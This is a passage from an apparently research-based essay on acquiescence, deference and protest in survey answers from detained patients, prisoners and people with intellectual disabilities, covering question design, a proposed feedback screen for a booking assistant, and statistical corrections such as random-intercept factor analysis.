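Acquiescence can't explain the Norwegian result, in which patients who reported more coercion rated quality lower. Agreeing raises the coercion score on 13 of the 15 coercion statements, and it also raises the score on the quality questionnaire. A patient who agreed completely with everything would therefore score about 3.5 out of 4 for coercion and 4 for quality, while one who disagreed with everything would score low on both. Either habit would make the two scores rise and fall together. If some of the 130 patients did acquiesce,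 the true link is probably stronger than the one the study found.

A person's general outlook is a more serious rival explanation. The Norwegian study cites research by Hansson and colleagues, who found that a general tendency to judge things positively or negatively was associated with more than half of the variation in psychiatric patients' ratings of their lives, needs, symptoms and treatment. A patient with a negative outlook would report more coercion and worse care even if staff had treated him the same as other patients.

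The direction of the difference also varies. The same study cites Goula and colleagues, who found in 2021 that involuntary patients were significantly more satisfied than voluntary ones. Deference caused by detention could explain this result, but so could the involuntary patients having been more ill and gained more from treatment.

### Description and protest

Suppose three nurses hold a patient down for an injection, and he later answers 1 out of 10 when a researcher asks whether he feels respected. His answer is probably accurate. If he also gives 1 to the soup, which he finished, he is protesting. If he gives 1 to the medication because he is sure he isn't ill, he is giving his honest opinion, although his doctor may have good reason to think it is wrong.

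One way to look for protest is to check whether angry patients give everything low ratings. In Norway, the more coerced patients gave significantly lower ratings to every aspect except privacy, which includes having a room of one's own. Norwegian hospitals commonly provide single rooms, so both groups were rating much the same rooms. This is only weak evidence that patients were answering the questions, because the more coerced patients also rated privacy lower on average, and the difference only just missed significance.

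The lowest ratings in that study came from ten patients who had entered hospital voluntarily and still felt highly coerced. Norwegian law generally forbids staff to use coercive measures on voluntary patients. If staff had pressured or threatened these ten into staying, their very low ratings would be fair. But ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and nobody recorded what staff had done to them.

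Low averages don't rule out deference by individuals, because deference and protest can cancel out. Imagine 100 detained patients. Twenty think their care deserves a 3 but say 9 because they want to go home, which adds 120 points to the total. Forty think it deserves a 5 but say 2 because they are furious, which takes 120 points off. The other 40 say what they think. The average is exactly right, even though 60 of the 100 ratings are false. The hospital could use the average to judge its care overall, but most of the individual ratings would mislead anyone who acted on them.

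### Patients who decline

Half of the eligible patients in the English study did not take part. According to Katsakou and colleagues, participants didn't differ substantially from the whole eligible group in recorded characteristics such as age, diagnosis, legal status and length of stay. But the records didn't include patients' opinions of the hospital, and Katsakou and colleagues acknowledge that non-participants may have been less satisfied. If the 792 non-participants had taken part and given an average rating of 4.5, only one point below the participants' average, the overall average would have been 5, the midpoint of the scale, instead of 5.5.

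In Norway, 61.3% of invited patients took part, according to the wards that kept count. The ethics committee's terms prevented the researchers from analysing those who did not. A nurse on each ward invited patients and reminded them at her own discretion, and patients posted the anonymous form into a sealed box in the staff area. An angry patient might refuse a nurse's request on principle, which would make the ratings too kind. A frightened patient might also refuse, or take part and write something harmless.

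### Forms handed out cell by cell

Prisoners in England and Wales rate their prisons in a survey run by HM Inspectorate of Prisons, which is independent of the prisons it inspects. *HMIP Prisoner Survey* (Reising, Bowstead and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. On the day of the survey, the inspectorate's own researchers draw a random sample from a list of everyone in the prison, ordered by cell. They take a paper form to each person selected, often while prisoners are locked up or at lunch, and explain that taking part is voluntary. Each person gets an envelope to seal the form in, which the researchers collect the same day or the next, and only the inspectorate sees the answers.

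This keeps prison officers out of the room, which should avoid much of the effect that care workers had in the Dutch study, but it doesn't always give a prisoner privacy. Someone who can't read the form can choose a helper, such as his cellmate or another man from the wing, and a researcher helps if no other arrangement suits him. If he is afraid of other prisoners, he may not want to say so to one of them. Anonymity is also limited, because the inspectorate tries to identify who wrote a form if it reveals an imminent and serious danger. Researchers rightly tell prisoners about this limit, but it gives a man in danger who doesn't want anyone to intervene a reason to leave the danger out.

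Prisoners might also exaggerate. Their answers reach the inspection team within four days, the inspectorate publishes a report, and the prison has to publish a response. A prisoner who wants better food may reasonably think a terrible score will help more than a mediocre one.

HMI Prisons' *Prisoner survey methodology, results and analyses* (2026) gives the figures for Risley, a men's prison in north-west England that held 1,013 people on 11 May 2026. The inspectorate aims for a margin of error of 7 percentage points with 95% confidence. In a very large population that takes 196 completed forms, but fewer are enough in a prison of this size, and the researchers then allow for a quarter of the forms not coming back:

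$$\frac{196}{1 + \frac{195}{1013}} \approx 164, \qquad \frac{164}{0.75} \approx 219$$

Of the 220 forms handed out, 202 came back (92%), so the missing answers could not have changed the results much. Of the 200 men who answered the question, 160 (80%) said that most staff treated them with respect. The figure would have been 73% if the other 20 had all answered no, and 82% if they had all answered yes. The same calculation gives a far wider range for Katsakou and colleagues' first interview, where more than half the scores were missing. Anywhere from 25% to 82% of all eligible patients might have scored above 5.

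The survey can miss a few people without lowering its response rate. If a prisoner is away from his cell and hasn't returned by the final check, the researchers may replace him with the next person on the list from the same wing. If a prisoner speaks too little English to understand their explanation of the survey and they have no translation, they don't take him to a telephone interpreter, because he might go only because he felt obliged to.

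We can learn almost nothing about candour from the response rate, because cautious and frank answers both count as returned forms. Nick Hardwick, Chief Inspector from 2010 to 2016, attributes the survey's exceptional response rates to prisoners' trust in the inspectorate and their hope that things will improve. He may be right, but prisoners locked in their cells also have an hour to spare for the form, and an official comes back to collect it. A nervous prisoner may find it easier to return a bland form than to refuse in person.

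The men at Risley were more positive about staff in general than about specific things staff did. While 80% said that most staff were respectful and 78% said that they could turn to a member of staff with a problem, only 35% said that staff normally answered the cell bell within five minutes, and only 36% said that anyone on the staff had talked to them in the past week about how they were getting on. Deference could produce this pattern if it is easier to report a slow bell than to call officers disrespectful. The prison may also have had decent officers but too few of them. In either case, the specific answers are more useful, as they were in the nursing homes, because an inspector can press a cell bell and time the response.

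### Prisoners' answers and prison conditions

Prison governors have long suspected that prisoners' ratings are too harsh. Camp (1999), in *Do Inmate Survey Data Reflect Prison Conditions?*, writes that American wardens instinctively see such ratings as little more than "individual and collective whining". He argues that the ratings can measure a prison only if average answers differ between prisons and the differences do not simply reflect who is in each one. Comparing schools by exam results raises a similar problem, because a school may do well by taking clever children.

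Earlier work by Camp and colleagues on prison staff shows how much the second test matters. On a simple average, one federal prison ranked 59th out of 80 for its staff's commitment to the organisation. It ranked 8th after the researchers allowed for differences between the people who answered.

Camp analyzed 1997 interviews with 3,167 men in 32 federal prisons about safety, noise and jobs. He found that their answers varied systematically between prisons, which supports using them to measure conditions. Habitual complaining would not easily explain this variation, unless some prisons had far more habitual complainers than the men's backgrounds would predict. However, the tests can't detect a distortion that every prison shares.

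In *Do Official Misconduct Data Tell the Same Story*, Daggett and Camp (2009) ranked prisons by how safe prisoners felt and by official records of rule-breaking, and found that the two rankings correlated. They also cite an earlier comparison in which prisoners' surveys gave more reliable measures of prison conditions than staff surveys did. Official records are an imperfect standard because officers decide what to write up, but prisoners don't control them, so the correlation is good evidence that prisoners' answers about safety contain real information. It can't show whether prisoners overstate or understate the danger, because rankings only compare prisons with one another.

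The British evidence is weaker. Fitzalan Howard and Wakeling analysed questionnaires from 21,353 prisoners in *Prisoner and staff perceptions of procedural justice in English and Welsh prisons* (2019). They combined 27 items into a score from 1 to 5 for how fairly prisoners thought the prison treated them, with 3 as neutral. Prisoners averaged 2.9, and staff averaged 3.2 on a similar scale about their own treatment. Prisons with better scores from prisoners had somewhat fewer recorded assaults and disturbances. The correlation was −0.3, so fairness scores could account for about 9% of the variation in incidents. Fitzalan Howard and Wakeling found the link only in training prisons and women's prisons when they analysed each type of prison separately, and they did not find that fairness scores predicted incidents in a regression covering 70 prisons.

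This is only weak evidence against the ratings, because fairness and violence are different things, and a very fair prison may still hold violent men. Prisoners may also be most guarded in their answers in the most dangerous prisons, which would weaken the correlation, though no one has tested that. Prisoners' scores were more closely related to those of staff, with a correlation of 0.5. Prisoners felt better treated where staff did, which would be unlikely if prisoners were answering at random or objecting to everything.

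Prisoners in open prisons, who can often leave during the day to work, gave the highest scores, at 3.10, and those in high-security "dispersal" prisons gave the lowest, at 2.60. Open prisons are presumably nicer places to live, but their residents also have privileges to lose and so a stronger reason to sound content. Either could explain the higher scores. The results for time served are clearer. The longer people had been in custody, the less fair they thought their treatment was. If they had gradually come to expect less, as Edith did, their scores would have risen. Scores did rise again among people who had served more than ten years of their sentence, perhaps because they had lowered their expectations by then or because the prison service had moved them somewhere better.

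### Private questions on a computer

Researchers could find out how much prisoners hold back from an interviewer by randomly assigning them to answer the same questions either aloud or on a private computer, then comparing the results. Such experiments in prisons have been difficult to find, but *An Introduction to the National Inmate Study* (Caspar, Krebs and colleagues, 2007) cites research outside prisons in which people reported more sensitive behaviour to a computer than to an interviewer.

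Caspar and colleagues relied on that research when they designed an American survey about sexual assault in prisons and jails, which they tested in eight facilities. Prisoners hear the questions through headphones and answer on a touchscreen that the interviewer can't see. The computer randomly gives some people questions about drugs and alcohol instead of sexual assault, and not even the interviewer knows who got which. Each session lasts about 30 minutes whatever the answers are, so nobody can tell from its length that someone has reported an assault. Prisoners who are too dangerous to leave their cells get a short paper form.

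All this protects people who fear reprisals, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Data Collections for the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003* (2004) lists as one reason for silence. It can't stop anyone from inventing an assault. Caspar and colleagues worried that some prisoners might hide an assault out of shame and that others might make one up to get the management into trouble. They didn't know which was more common.

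Even when people answer in private, the wording of a question can affect what they report. Wolff, Blitz and colleagues (2006), in *Sexual Violence Inside Prisons*, used private computers to question 6,964 men and 564 women in one state's prisons, and the proportion who reported sexual victimisation still varied significantly with the phrasing. Some prisoners also prefer an interviewer to a computer. In *Behind bars*, a study of women's prisons in Brazil, researchers offered a tablet with recorded questions to protect confidentiality, but most of the women asked for an interview instead. The researchers thought that little schooling and difficulty with the tablet might be the reason. A kind interviewer may well get more accurate answers than a tablet from women who find the device confusing.

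### Acquiescence in custody

Nobody seems to have measured acquiescence directly among prisoners or detained patients. Psychologists have tested prisoners and people in disputed confession cases for suggestibility and compliance, but those are different tendencies. Matikka and Vesala's figures for acquiescence, 11% to 36%, come from people with intellectual disabilities, and it would be a mistake to apply them to people in custody.

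Some questionnaires come close to making a count possible. The pilot version of *The Forensic Restrictiveness Questionnaire*, for patients in secure hospitals, has 56 statements, some worded in the opposite direction to the others to reduce the effects of fatigue. But mixed wording isn't enough to make a reversed pair, because a patient can sincerely agree with both "Staff stop me doing what I want" and "The restrictions on the ward make sense."

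Risley's published percentages at least limit how many men can have given the same answer to every question. Only 18% of the men who answered said that they could get their stored property promptly, so no more than about 18% can have ticked yes throughout, regardless of the question. Only 3% said that they couldn't have a daily shower, so no more than about 3% can have answered no throughout. The true figures are probably much lower, because some of the 35 men who said they could get their property presumably can. These limits don't cover men with only a mild lean towards yes, who could be far more numerous.

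The inspectorate has a large archive, but its staff correct many contradictory answers before analysis. When a follow-up answer conflicts with an earlier one, they generally assume the earlier answer is right and change the later one to match. This is sensible when the aim is to describe a prison, but a researcher who wanted to count the contradictions would have to go back to the original forms.

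## Which ways of asking reduce false agreement?

Rewording a question is often easier than changing who asks it, and researchers have suggested dozens of ways to do it. Many of these remove one kind of false answer but risk adding another. For example, an either/or question avoids habitual yes answers because it offers no single statement to agree with, but some people just repeat its last option.

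In *The adaptation of self-report measures to the needs of people*, Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues (2022) collected 161 recommendations from 49 studies of how to question people with intellectual disabilities. They merged similar recommendations, leaving 74, and rated their confidence in each by how sound, consistent, detailed and relevant the evidence was. Their confidence was high for 20, moderate for 43, low for 10 and very low for one.

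Some advice is rated highly without having been tested in an experiment. Promising people that carers won't see their answers is rated highly on ethical grounds. Using a neutral interviewer is also rated highly, with a note that the interviewer's influence needs more research. Kooijmans and colleagues admit that most of the recommendations rest on clinical experience and researchers' own interpretations, and that they apply mainly to people with borderline to mild disabilities. Answer options are the best-researched topic.

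### Yes/no, either/or and open questions

Sigelman and colleagues concluded in 1981 that interviewers should generally avoid yes/no questions because they encourage acquiescence, but the people they interviewed found either/or questions harder to answer. The 2022 review reports high confidence that more people with intellectual disabilities understand yes/no questions than any other kind. It reports low confidence in replacing them with either/or questions because later results conflict. A service that switches may get fewer false yeses from some residents and no usable answer from others.

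The tendency to choose the last option also depends on the wording. In Rubin's experiment, it did not appear with the version "usually satisfied or usually dissatisfied". Rubin also tested each format with and without happy and sad faces, and multiple choice with five faces produced the most accurate answers and the highest response rate. This may be because all five faces are on the page at once, so people don't have to remember the options or repeat the last one they heard.

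An open question does not suggest an answer. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) measured how much that matters among members of the American public. After each question in a draft health survey, they asked people how they had understood it, randomly assigning them to either open or yes/no follow-ups. After a question about judging people by their own actions, for instance, some were asked who they had pictured doing the judging. Others were asked whether they had thought mainly of strangers, an interpretation the researchers had chosen because it was unlikely.

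In 67 interviews, people accepted an unlikely interpretation as their only one in 38.6% of yes/no follow-ups and volunteered it as their only one in 9.6% of open follow-ups. Including people who gave it alongside another interpretation, the figures are 45.2% and 22.8%. Some of the extra yeses may be honest, since people can recognise a thought they wouldn't have volunteered. But people without a bachelor's degree accepted the suggestion 53% of the time, compared with 31% for graduates, while the open follow-ups showed no such gap (21% and 26%). Many surveys also find more acquiescence among less educated people, so it probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

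Checking a doubtful yes by asking "Did you understand the question?" or "Is that what you meant?" can produce another false yes, because those are yes/no questions too. Asking for an example is better, and Kooijmans and colleagues have moderate confidence in this approach, but it only works for people who can put an example into words.

### Shorter scales, pictures and "don't know"

The review recommends, with high confidence, limiting scales to three options for people with mild to moderate disabilities and to five for people in the borderline to mild range. Short scales are easier to use but lose detail. A resident whose care has gone from poor to slightly less poor may have to choose the same answer both times.

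Splitting the question in two recovers some of that detail. An interviewer first asks a man whether he likes his room, then whether he likes it a little or a lot. The review also reports high confidence in this method, but the first step is still a yes/no question. If he says yes out of habit, his second answer gives the strength of an opinion he may not hold.

Pictures help people who can't read, provided they recognise what the pictures stand for. The man in the supported-living home, for example, may have taken the thumbs-up to mean "carry on". For his thesis, Kooijmans showed eight people with mild or borderline disabilities photographs, drawings and pictograms, and all but one preferred the photographs. He points out that following people's preferences doesn't necessarily improve their understanding. Drinking glasses filled to different levels, meant to represent answers from "never"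 to "always", did not seem to help.

A "don't know" option gives confused people an alternative to guessing or saying yes, and the review expresses high confidence in it. However, someone with an opinion may choose it to finish sooner. It may also fail with people who say yes to hide their confusion, because choosing it means admitting that they are confused. An adviser with a mild intellectual disability made a good suggestion to Kooijmans, which was to label the option "This question is difficult" so that choosing it puts the blame on the question.

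### The trouble with negative wording

Reversed questions can expose acquiescence only in people who understand them. Kooijmans found that statements beginning "I refrain from" were among the most confusing in an existing questionnaire about everyday skills. One participant said that he never did anything to hurt others. But he answered "never" to a statement that he refrained from hurting or embarrassing people, when "always" would have matched what he meant.

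If the questionnaire had also included "I say things that hurt people", he would have answered "never" to both statements, and a researcher would have counted a kind man as a nay-sayer. Mistakes like his can also hide other people's acquiescence. Suppose that out of 100 residents, 20 always say yes and 10 others make his mistake. Subtracting the double noes from the double yeses gives 10, half the true number of yes-sayers.

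The review makes two conflicting recommendations: using only positively worded questions (moderate confidence) and including some questions that detect bias (high confidence). A reasonable compromise is to use a plain opposite, such as "sad" instead of "not happy", which the review also rates highly. A service could ask a few pairs of questions with opposite wording to check for bias, and leave them out of the satisfaction score.

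Mixing positively and negatively worded statements can work well with the general public. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* reports how users rated a chatbot for relationship problems on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they gave 3.50 to a statement that the chatbot had explained its purpose well and 2.43 to a statement that it had given no indication of its purpose. If two statements are exact opposites and people answer consistently, the averages should add up to 6, and a general tendency to agree would raise the total. These add up to 5.93, so this pair shows no sign of that tendency.

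### Does an adapted questionnaire work better?

Kooijmans knew of no published study that had checked whether adapting a questionnaire for people with intellectual disabilities made it easier to understand and more valid. He and his co-workers therefore ran one, using 30 of the 238 items in a questionnaire about everyday skills. Eighteen adults with mild or borderline disabilities answered the original items and explained their answers. The researchers then rewrote the items, and most of the group came back to answer the new version. Carers also completed both versions.

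The original answer scale required people to work out whether they could do something, whether they needed help or a reminder, and how often they did it, then combine these into one number from 0 to 3. Many answered only how often they did it. The adapted version split the scale into two steps, added photographs to the first, and used plainer wording and shorter instructions.

| | Original | Adapted |
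|---|---|---|
| Answers that showed good understanding | 65% | 86% |
| Scores that matched the person's own explanation | 71% | 88% |
| Scores that were higher than the explanation justified | 24% | 8% |
| Times a participant marked a question as difficult | 44 | 16 |
| Average self-rating (0 to 3) | 2.35 | 2.08 |
| Average carer rating (0 to 3) | 1.70 | 1.84 |

The gap between participants' and carers' ratings shrank from 0.65 to 0.24, mainly because participants rated themselves lower. Much of the excess in the original scores apparently came from a confusing scale, though carers could easily have read it as overconfidence. Kooijmans suggests that acquiescence may also have fallen as people understood more. But the study did not test for acquiescence, and misreading the scale could explain the high scores without it.

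Everyone answered the original version first, so practice may have made the second one easier. The two researchers who did the interviews also judged how well people had understood, and presumably knew which version they were judging. The published tests on the percentages are based on hundreds of answers from fewer than 20 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. All the changes were made at once, so nobody can tell which ones helped. The study is still good evidence that adapting the questionnaire made it easier to understand, but weaker evidence that the answers became more accurate, because carers can be wrong as well.

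### Screening, privacy and helpers

Easier questions also lead more people to respond. Kooijmans cites research in which 83% of people with mild to moderate disabilities responded to an accessible loneliness questionnaire, compared with 25% for a less accessible one. People who respond only to the accessible version probably find any questionnaire harder than the others do, so the survey may represent people better but contain more false yeses.

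Screening questions at the start can identify people who don't understand the answer options or who say yes to everything. Leaving these people out makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also loses their views, including those of some who could have answered other questions well. The review reports high confidence in using a pre-test as practice instead, which excludes nobody, and advises against excluding people because of their IQ.

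If a computer reads the questions aloud, people who can't read don't need a care worker beside them, and a care worker's presence seemed to raise ratings in the Dutch experiment. The review rates confidence in this method as moderate, but nobody is there to notice when someone is confused. Confidence is low for letting someone sit in to clarify questions and moderate for using trained peers as interviewers. One way to get most of the benefits would be for a peer or stranger to teach the person to use the buttons with a few practice questions and then leave the room.

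### Ratings of chatbots

Researchers have started giving small numbers of people with intellectual disabilities assistants like the one on the house tablet. In *I Can Do It*, Nadeeshani, Johnstone and colleagues (2026) gave screen-based voice assistants to 17 adults and four support workers at five Australian sites for eight weeks. Ten adults took part in *Co-design and Feasibility Testing of an AI-Based Virtual Reality Application*, a study of an app that prepares people for healthcare visits. An earlier survey about ChatGPT, *Bridging the digital divide for persons with intellectual disabilities*, covered 15 people and four support staff.

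Measurements of acquiescence in such ratings have been hard to find, and groups of this size are hardly large enough to provide them. If five of 17 participants said yes to both a question and its reverse, the rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 10% to 56%.

*Digital biomarker co‐design with patients and caregivers* reports a larger sample from dementia research, in which 163 people rated a chatbot that telephones them to test their memory and speech. The study covers people from the stage before any symptoms to early dementia, and the average rating was 70.4 out of 100. The standard scale used for the ratings alternates praise and criticism, so someone who strongly agreed with every statement would score 50. Blanket agreement would therefore have lowered the average and can't explain the good result.

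Some chatbot questionnaires lack that protection. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the chatbot's performance. Users rated statements about usefulness and ease of use before and after using the chatbot, and all the statements were favourable. Someone who agreed with every statement would give the same high scores both times, and those scores would look just like the scores of someone whose high expectations had determined their ratings.

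### A new feedback screen

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the optician's appointment amount to a yes/no question, "Was this helpful?", right after a cheerful message implying that it was. It would be better to ask the man what he wanted before showing him what the assistant had done.

Once he has made his request, the tablet could play the question "Who do you want to see?" and show two labelled photographs, one of a dentist and one of an optician. Smaller buttons underneath would say "Someone else" and "This question is difficult". If he pressed the dentist, the software would find that his choice differed from the booking, correct the appointment and log the failure, without him having to criticise anyone. If the tablet instead asked "Did you want the optician?", he might well say yes.

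The photographs shouldn't depend entirely on the assistant's understanding of the request. If it had misheard "dentist", both photographs could be wrong. A fixed set of common appointments would be safer, although a longer list is harder to use.

The order of the options should vary at random, both on the screen and in the recording. Imagine 100 residents who all asked for a dentist. Seventy remember and choose correctly, ten always press whichever option they heard last, and 20 guess:

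| | Dentist comes last | Dentist comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the dentist | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Press the optician | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The difference between the two averages is 70, the number of residents who actually chose. Random order therefore gives the right figure for a group without anybody answering twice. But to find out whether a particular man always presses the last option, the tablet has to repeat some choices with the positions swapped. It should do this rarely, and preferably when he next books something, so that the repeat doesn't seem like a correction.

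Some feedback is about taste, such as whether he prefers short or long replies. The tablet could show him one of each and ask which he would keep. His choice can't be checked against a request, so it matters more here to repeat the question with the order of the options swapped.

His support worker needs to know when the appointment is, but not that he corrected the tablet, so the software should send her the booking without his answer. It should tell him this in advance, along with any exceptions. She can still see what he presses if she is sitting next to him. Asking him later, when he is alone, would be more private, but by then he may have forgotten what he asked for. A booking is worth checking at once, but questions of taste can wait until he is alone.

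The evidence for these changes is uneven:

| Change | Evidence | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what he wants before showing the booking | Conrad and colleagues found that suggesting an answer drew extra agreement | That the same happens with a booking on a tablet |
| Offer two concrete choices | Mixed; the review has low confidence in either/or questions | That photographs and concrete choices make them easier |
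| Vary the order | Rubin found that half of his sample repeated the last option | That people do the same on a touchscreen |
| Add "This question is difficult" | The review has high confidence in a "don't know" option | That this label works better than "don't know" |
| Keep the answer from staff | The Dutch experiment found higher ratings with a care worker present | That secrecy helps when the worker is nearby |

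Nobody seems to have tested these changes together. Researchers could ask residents to make practice bookings, deliberately get half of them wrong, and randomly give each resident either the old thumbs screen or the new one. They could then count how many of the wrong bookings each screen recorded as successes. If the old screen recorded 60% of them as successes and the new one 30%, a trial with one wrong booking per resident would need about 42 residents per screen for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

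## Can statistics separate agreement from opinion in survey answers?

If a service suspects that many residents agreed out of habit, it can try several statistical methods to estimate that habit from the answers it has already collected and subtract it. These methods can remove much of the effect of acquiescence from a well-designed questionnaire, but they often improve individual scores less than their results suggest, and they don't detect deference.

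Most statistical methods for separating agreement from opinion start from a simple model in which an answer is the sum of the person's opinion, a general lean towards agreement, and random error. Suppose a resident called Colin rates two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He thinks that staff rarely listen, so his honest answers would be 2 to "Staff listen to me" and 4 to "Staff ignore me". His lean adds 1 to each, so he answers 3 and 5. The service reverses his answer about being ignored by subtracting it from 6, which gives 1. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, which matches his honest answer to "Staff listen to me".

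In symbols, *t* is his opinion, measured from the midpoint of the scale, *a* is his lean, and each *e* is a random error:

$$y_{\text{listen}} = 3 + t + a + e_1, \qquad y_{\text{ignore}} = 3 - t + a + e_2$$

If the errors are small, his opinion is half the difference between the answers, (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and his lean is their average minus 3, (3 + 5)/2 − 3 = +1. A balanced scale, which has equal numbers of statements worded in each direction, applies the same method to more pairs, so the errors tend to average out.

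This doesn't work if the statements are "Staff listen to me" and "Staff are kind to me". If Colin thinks equally little of their kindness, he answers 3 to both, and both answers contain *t* + *a*. A neutral resident with no lean would also answer 3 to both, as would a resident who admires the staff but leans towards disagreeing. We couldn't tell the three apart even if we added a hundred more positive statements.

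Even a balanced scale can't fully cancel a tendency to agree when honest answers are near the ends of the scale. If Colin thought that staff never listened, his honest answers would be 1 and 5. His tendency to agree raises the 1 to 2 but can't raise the 5, so he scores 1.5 instead of 1. If he strongly agreed with everything, he would get a neutral score of 3 whatever he thought of the staff, so the score wouldn't show his opinion.

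### Estimating the lean

The simplest correction is to subtract each person's average answer from all of their answers. The *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* does this for Brazilian pupils, using 54 pairs of roughly opposite statements. A pupil who uses the scale evenly answers a pair with, say, 1 and 5 or 2 and 4, and averages 3. If another pupil averages 3.6 before the negative statements are reverse-scored, the researchers subtract 3.6 from each of that pupil's answers. An answer of 4 from this pupil then becomes 0.4, while a 4 from the first pupil becomes 1.

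They also subtract the average from the answers to 54 questions that have no opposite, such as "How well can you learn new things?" This assumes that a pupil's tendency to agree or disagree is the same on those questions. In the raw answers of about 50,000 pupils, the factor that should have represented kindness and trust largely separated negative statements from positive ones, even on subjects like concentration and temper. After the correction, 16 of the 18 skills fell under the broad traits the researchers had expected.

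On a balanced scale, though, the subtraction doesn't change a person's total score. Colin's average is 4, and subtracting it from his answers of 3 and 5 leaves −1 and 1, so the difference between them is still −2. Reversing half the statements had already cancelled his tendency to agree, so the correction can only matter for single answers or for scales with more statements in one direction than the other.

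Random-intercept factor analysis estimates the lean from a whole group's answers. Ordinary factor analysis uses the correlations between answers to infer a few underlying opinions or traits. The random-intercept version adds one term, here for a questionnaire about a single opinion:

$$y_{ij} = \mu_i + \zeta_j + \lambda_i f_j + e_{ij}$$

Person *j*'s answer to statement *i* is *y<sub>ij</sub>*. The average answer to the statement is *μ<sub>i</sub>*, and the person's opinion is *f<sub>j</sub>*. *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the statement reflects that opinion, and is negative for statements like "Staff ignore me". The new term, *ζ<sub>j</sub>*, is the person's lean, which varies between people but not between statements. The error is *e<sub>ij</sub>*.

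The model can estimate how much people's leans vary without first estimating each person's lean, because this variation affects the correlations between answers. It makes answers to similarly worded statements correlate more strongly and answers to opposite statements correlate less negatively. But if every resident added exactly 1 to every answer, the correlations wouldn't change. The extra point would be included in the average answers, *μ<sub>i</sub>*, and the model would show no lean.

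In *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, Aichholzer (2014) found that this approach fitted two personality questionnaires better than standard factor analysis and gave a clearer picture of the traits they measure. Santalla-Banderali and Alvarado (2022) report something similar in *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*. Among 500 workers, mostly in Ecuador, a questionnaire about work performance seemed to measure a single quality only after the researchers controlled for acquiescence.

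Item-response models estimate how likely a person is to choose each answer, and some split the choice into steps. *Validity of Three IRT Models* describes a version for five-point scales in which a person first chooses whether to take the midpoint. If they don't take it, they choose whether to agree or disagree, and then whether to do so mildly or strongly. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026) applies a six-point version to 477 people's ratings of their own thinking skills. This model corrects for a preference for middle or extreme answers, but it attributes the choice between agreeing and disagreeing entirely to opinion, so it would count acquiescence as opinion.

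Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A New Model for Acquiescence*, allow for two routes to agreement, one through the person's opinion and one through acquiescence. In a simplified version, a resident agrees automatically with probability *a*. Otherwise she consults her opinion, which leads her to agree with praise of the staff with probability *p* and with criticism of them with probability 1 − *p*:

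$$P(\text{agree with praise}) = a + (1-a)p, \qquad P(\text{agree with criticism}) = a + (1-a)(1-p)$$

The two probabilities add up to 1 + *a*. If she agrees with 80% of the praise and 50% of the criticism, the sum is 1.3, so she agrees automatically 30% of the time. Solving for *p* gives 0.71, so going by her opinion alone, she would have agreed with 71% of the praise and 29% of the criticism. The gap between those is 43 percentage points (before rounding), compared with only 30 in her actual answers. In this model acquiescence replaces her opinion some of the time instead of adding to it, so a balanced scale would show the correct direction of her opinion but understate its strength.

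| Method | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each person's average | Unreversed answers to several pairs of opposite statements | If the statements aren't true opposites, a real opinion can look like a lean |
| Random-intercept factor analysis | Unreversed answers from hundreds of people, with statements in both directions | It may find no solution when the questionnaire is short and the lean is small |
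| Item-response model with an acquiescence step | Answers from many people, with statements in both directions | The result depends on how the model assumes acquiescence works |

No method in the table can estimate acquiescence from the Dutch satisfaction survey or the seven questions put to detained patients in England, because all of those items are positively worded.

### Better fit, same scores

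Nobody knows the honest scores that a correction is supposed to recover from real residents' answers, so Nieto and colleagues used simulated people. They generated consistent answers to four-point questionnaires, with half the statements worded in each direction, then made some of the answers inconsistent and tried to recover the original scores. Each sample contained 200, 500 or 1,000 simulated people, 40% of whom answered between 10% and 50% of the statements inconsistently.

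They spoiled the answers in three ways, in separate simulations. They then scored everyone with an ordinary one-factor model, which ignores the problem, and with a random-intercept model. The last two columns show how closely those scores correlated with the originals, on average:

| Problem | How they changed the answers | Ordinary model | Random-intercept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Flipped answers to negative statements | 0.93 | 0.90 |
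| Difficulty | Flipped answers to statements that were untrue of the person | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Acquiescence | Moved answers towards agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The random-intercept model never did better on average than the ordinary model, and it did slightly worse when people answered carelessly. Yet it fitted the data far better. When careless people misanswered half of the statements, the ordinary model averaged 0.51 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is good, while the random-intercept model was close to 1.

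The correlations in the table are also high in large part because both models recovered almost perfectly the scores of the 60% of people whose answers were unchanged. Correction gave almost no benefit to those who needed it most, the careless people who misanswered half of the statements. For them, the correlation was only 0.19 with the ordinary model and 0.01 with the random-intercept model.

A model can fit well, meaning that it reproduces the pattern of answers across the group, without explaining why a particular person answered as he did. Suppose Colin answers 5 to both "Staff listen to me" and "Staff ignore me". He may have agreed out of habit, in which case his answers reveal nothing about the staff. Or he may be satisfied with the staff and have misread "ignore" because he expected only positive statements, in which case his opinion is a 5. A random-intercept model gives him a strong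 tendency to agree and a neutral opinion in both cases.

A dissatisfied man who makes the same mistake answers 1 and 1, and the model gives him a low lean and, again, a neutral opinion. In the simulation of carelessness, the inconsistent people's estimated leans rose and fell with their true opinions. A researcher who treated those leans as habit would have discarded information about what these people thought.

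With acquiescence, the lack of improvement has a simpler explanation, because a balanced scale has already cancelled most of the bias. *Controlling Acquiescence Bias with Multidimensional IRT Modeling* likewise notes that adding up the answers on a balanced scale and modelling acquiescence explicitly can each control it, under certain assumptions.

Nieto and colleagues checked their findings on 329 Chilean students, comparing questionnaire scores with grades from university records. The random-intercept model fitted a scale of effort much better than the ordinary model did, but the link between effort and grades hardly changed (0.37 instead of 0.38). Results for conscientiousness and self-esteem were similar.

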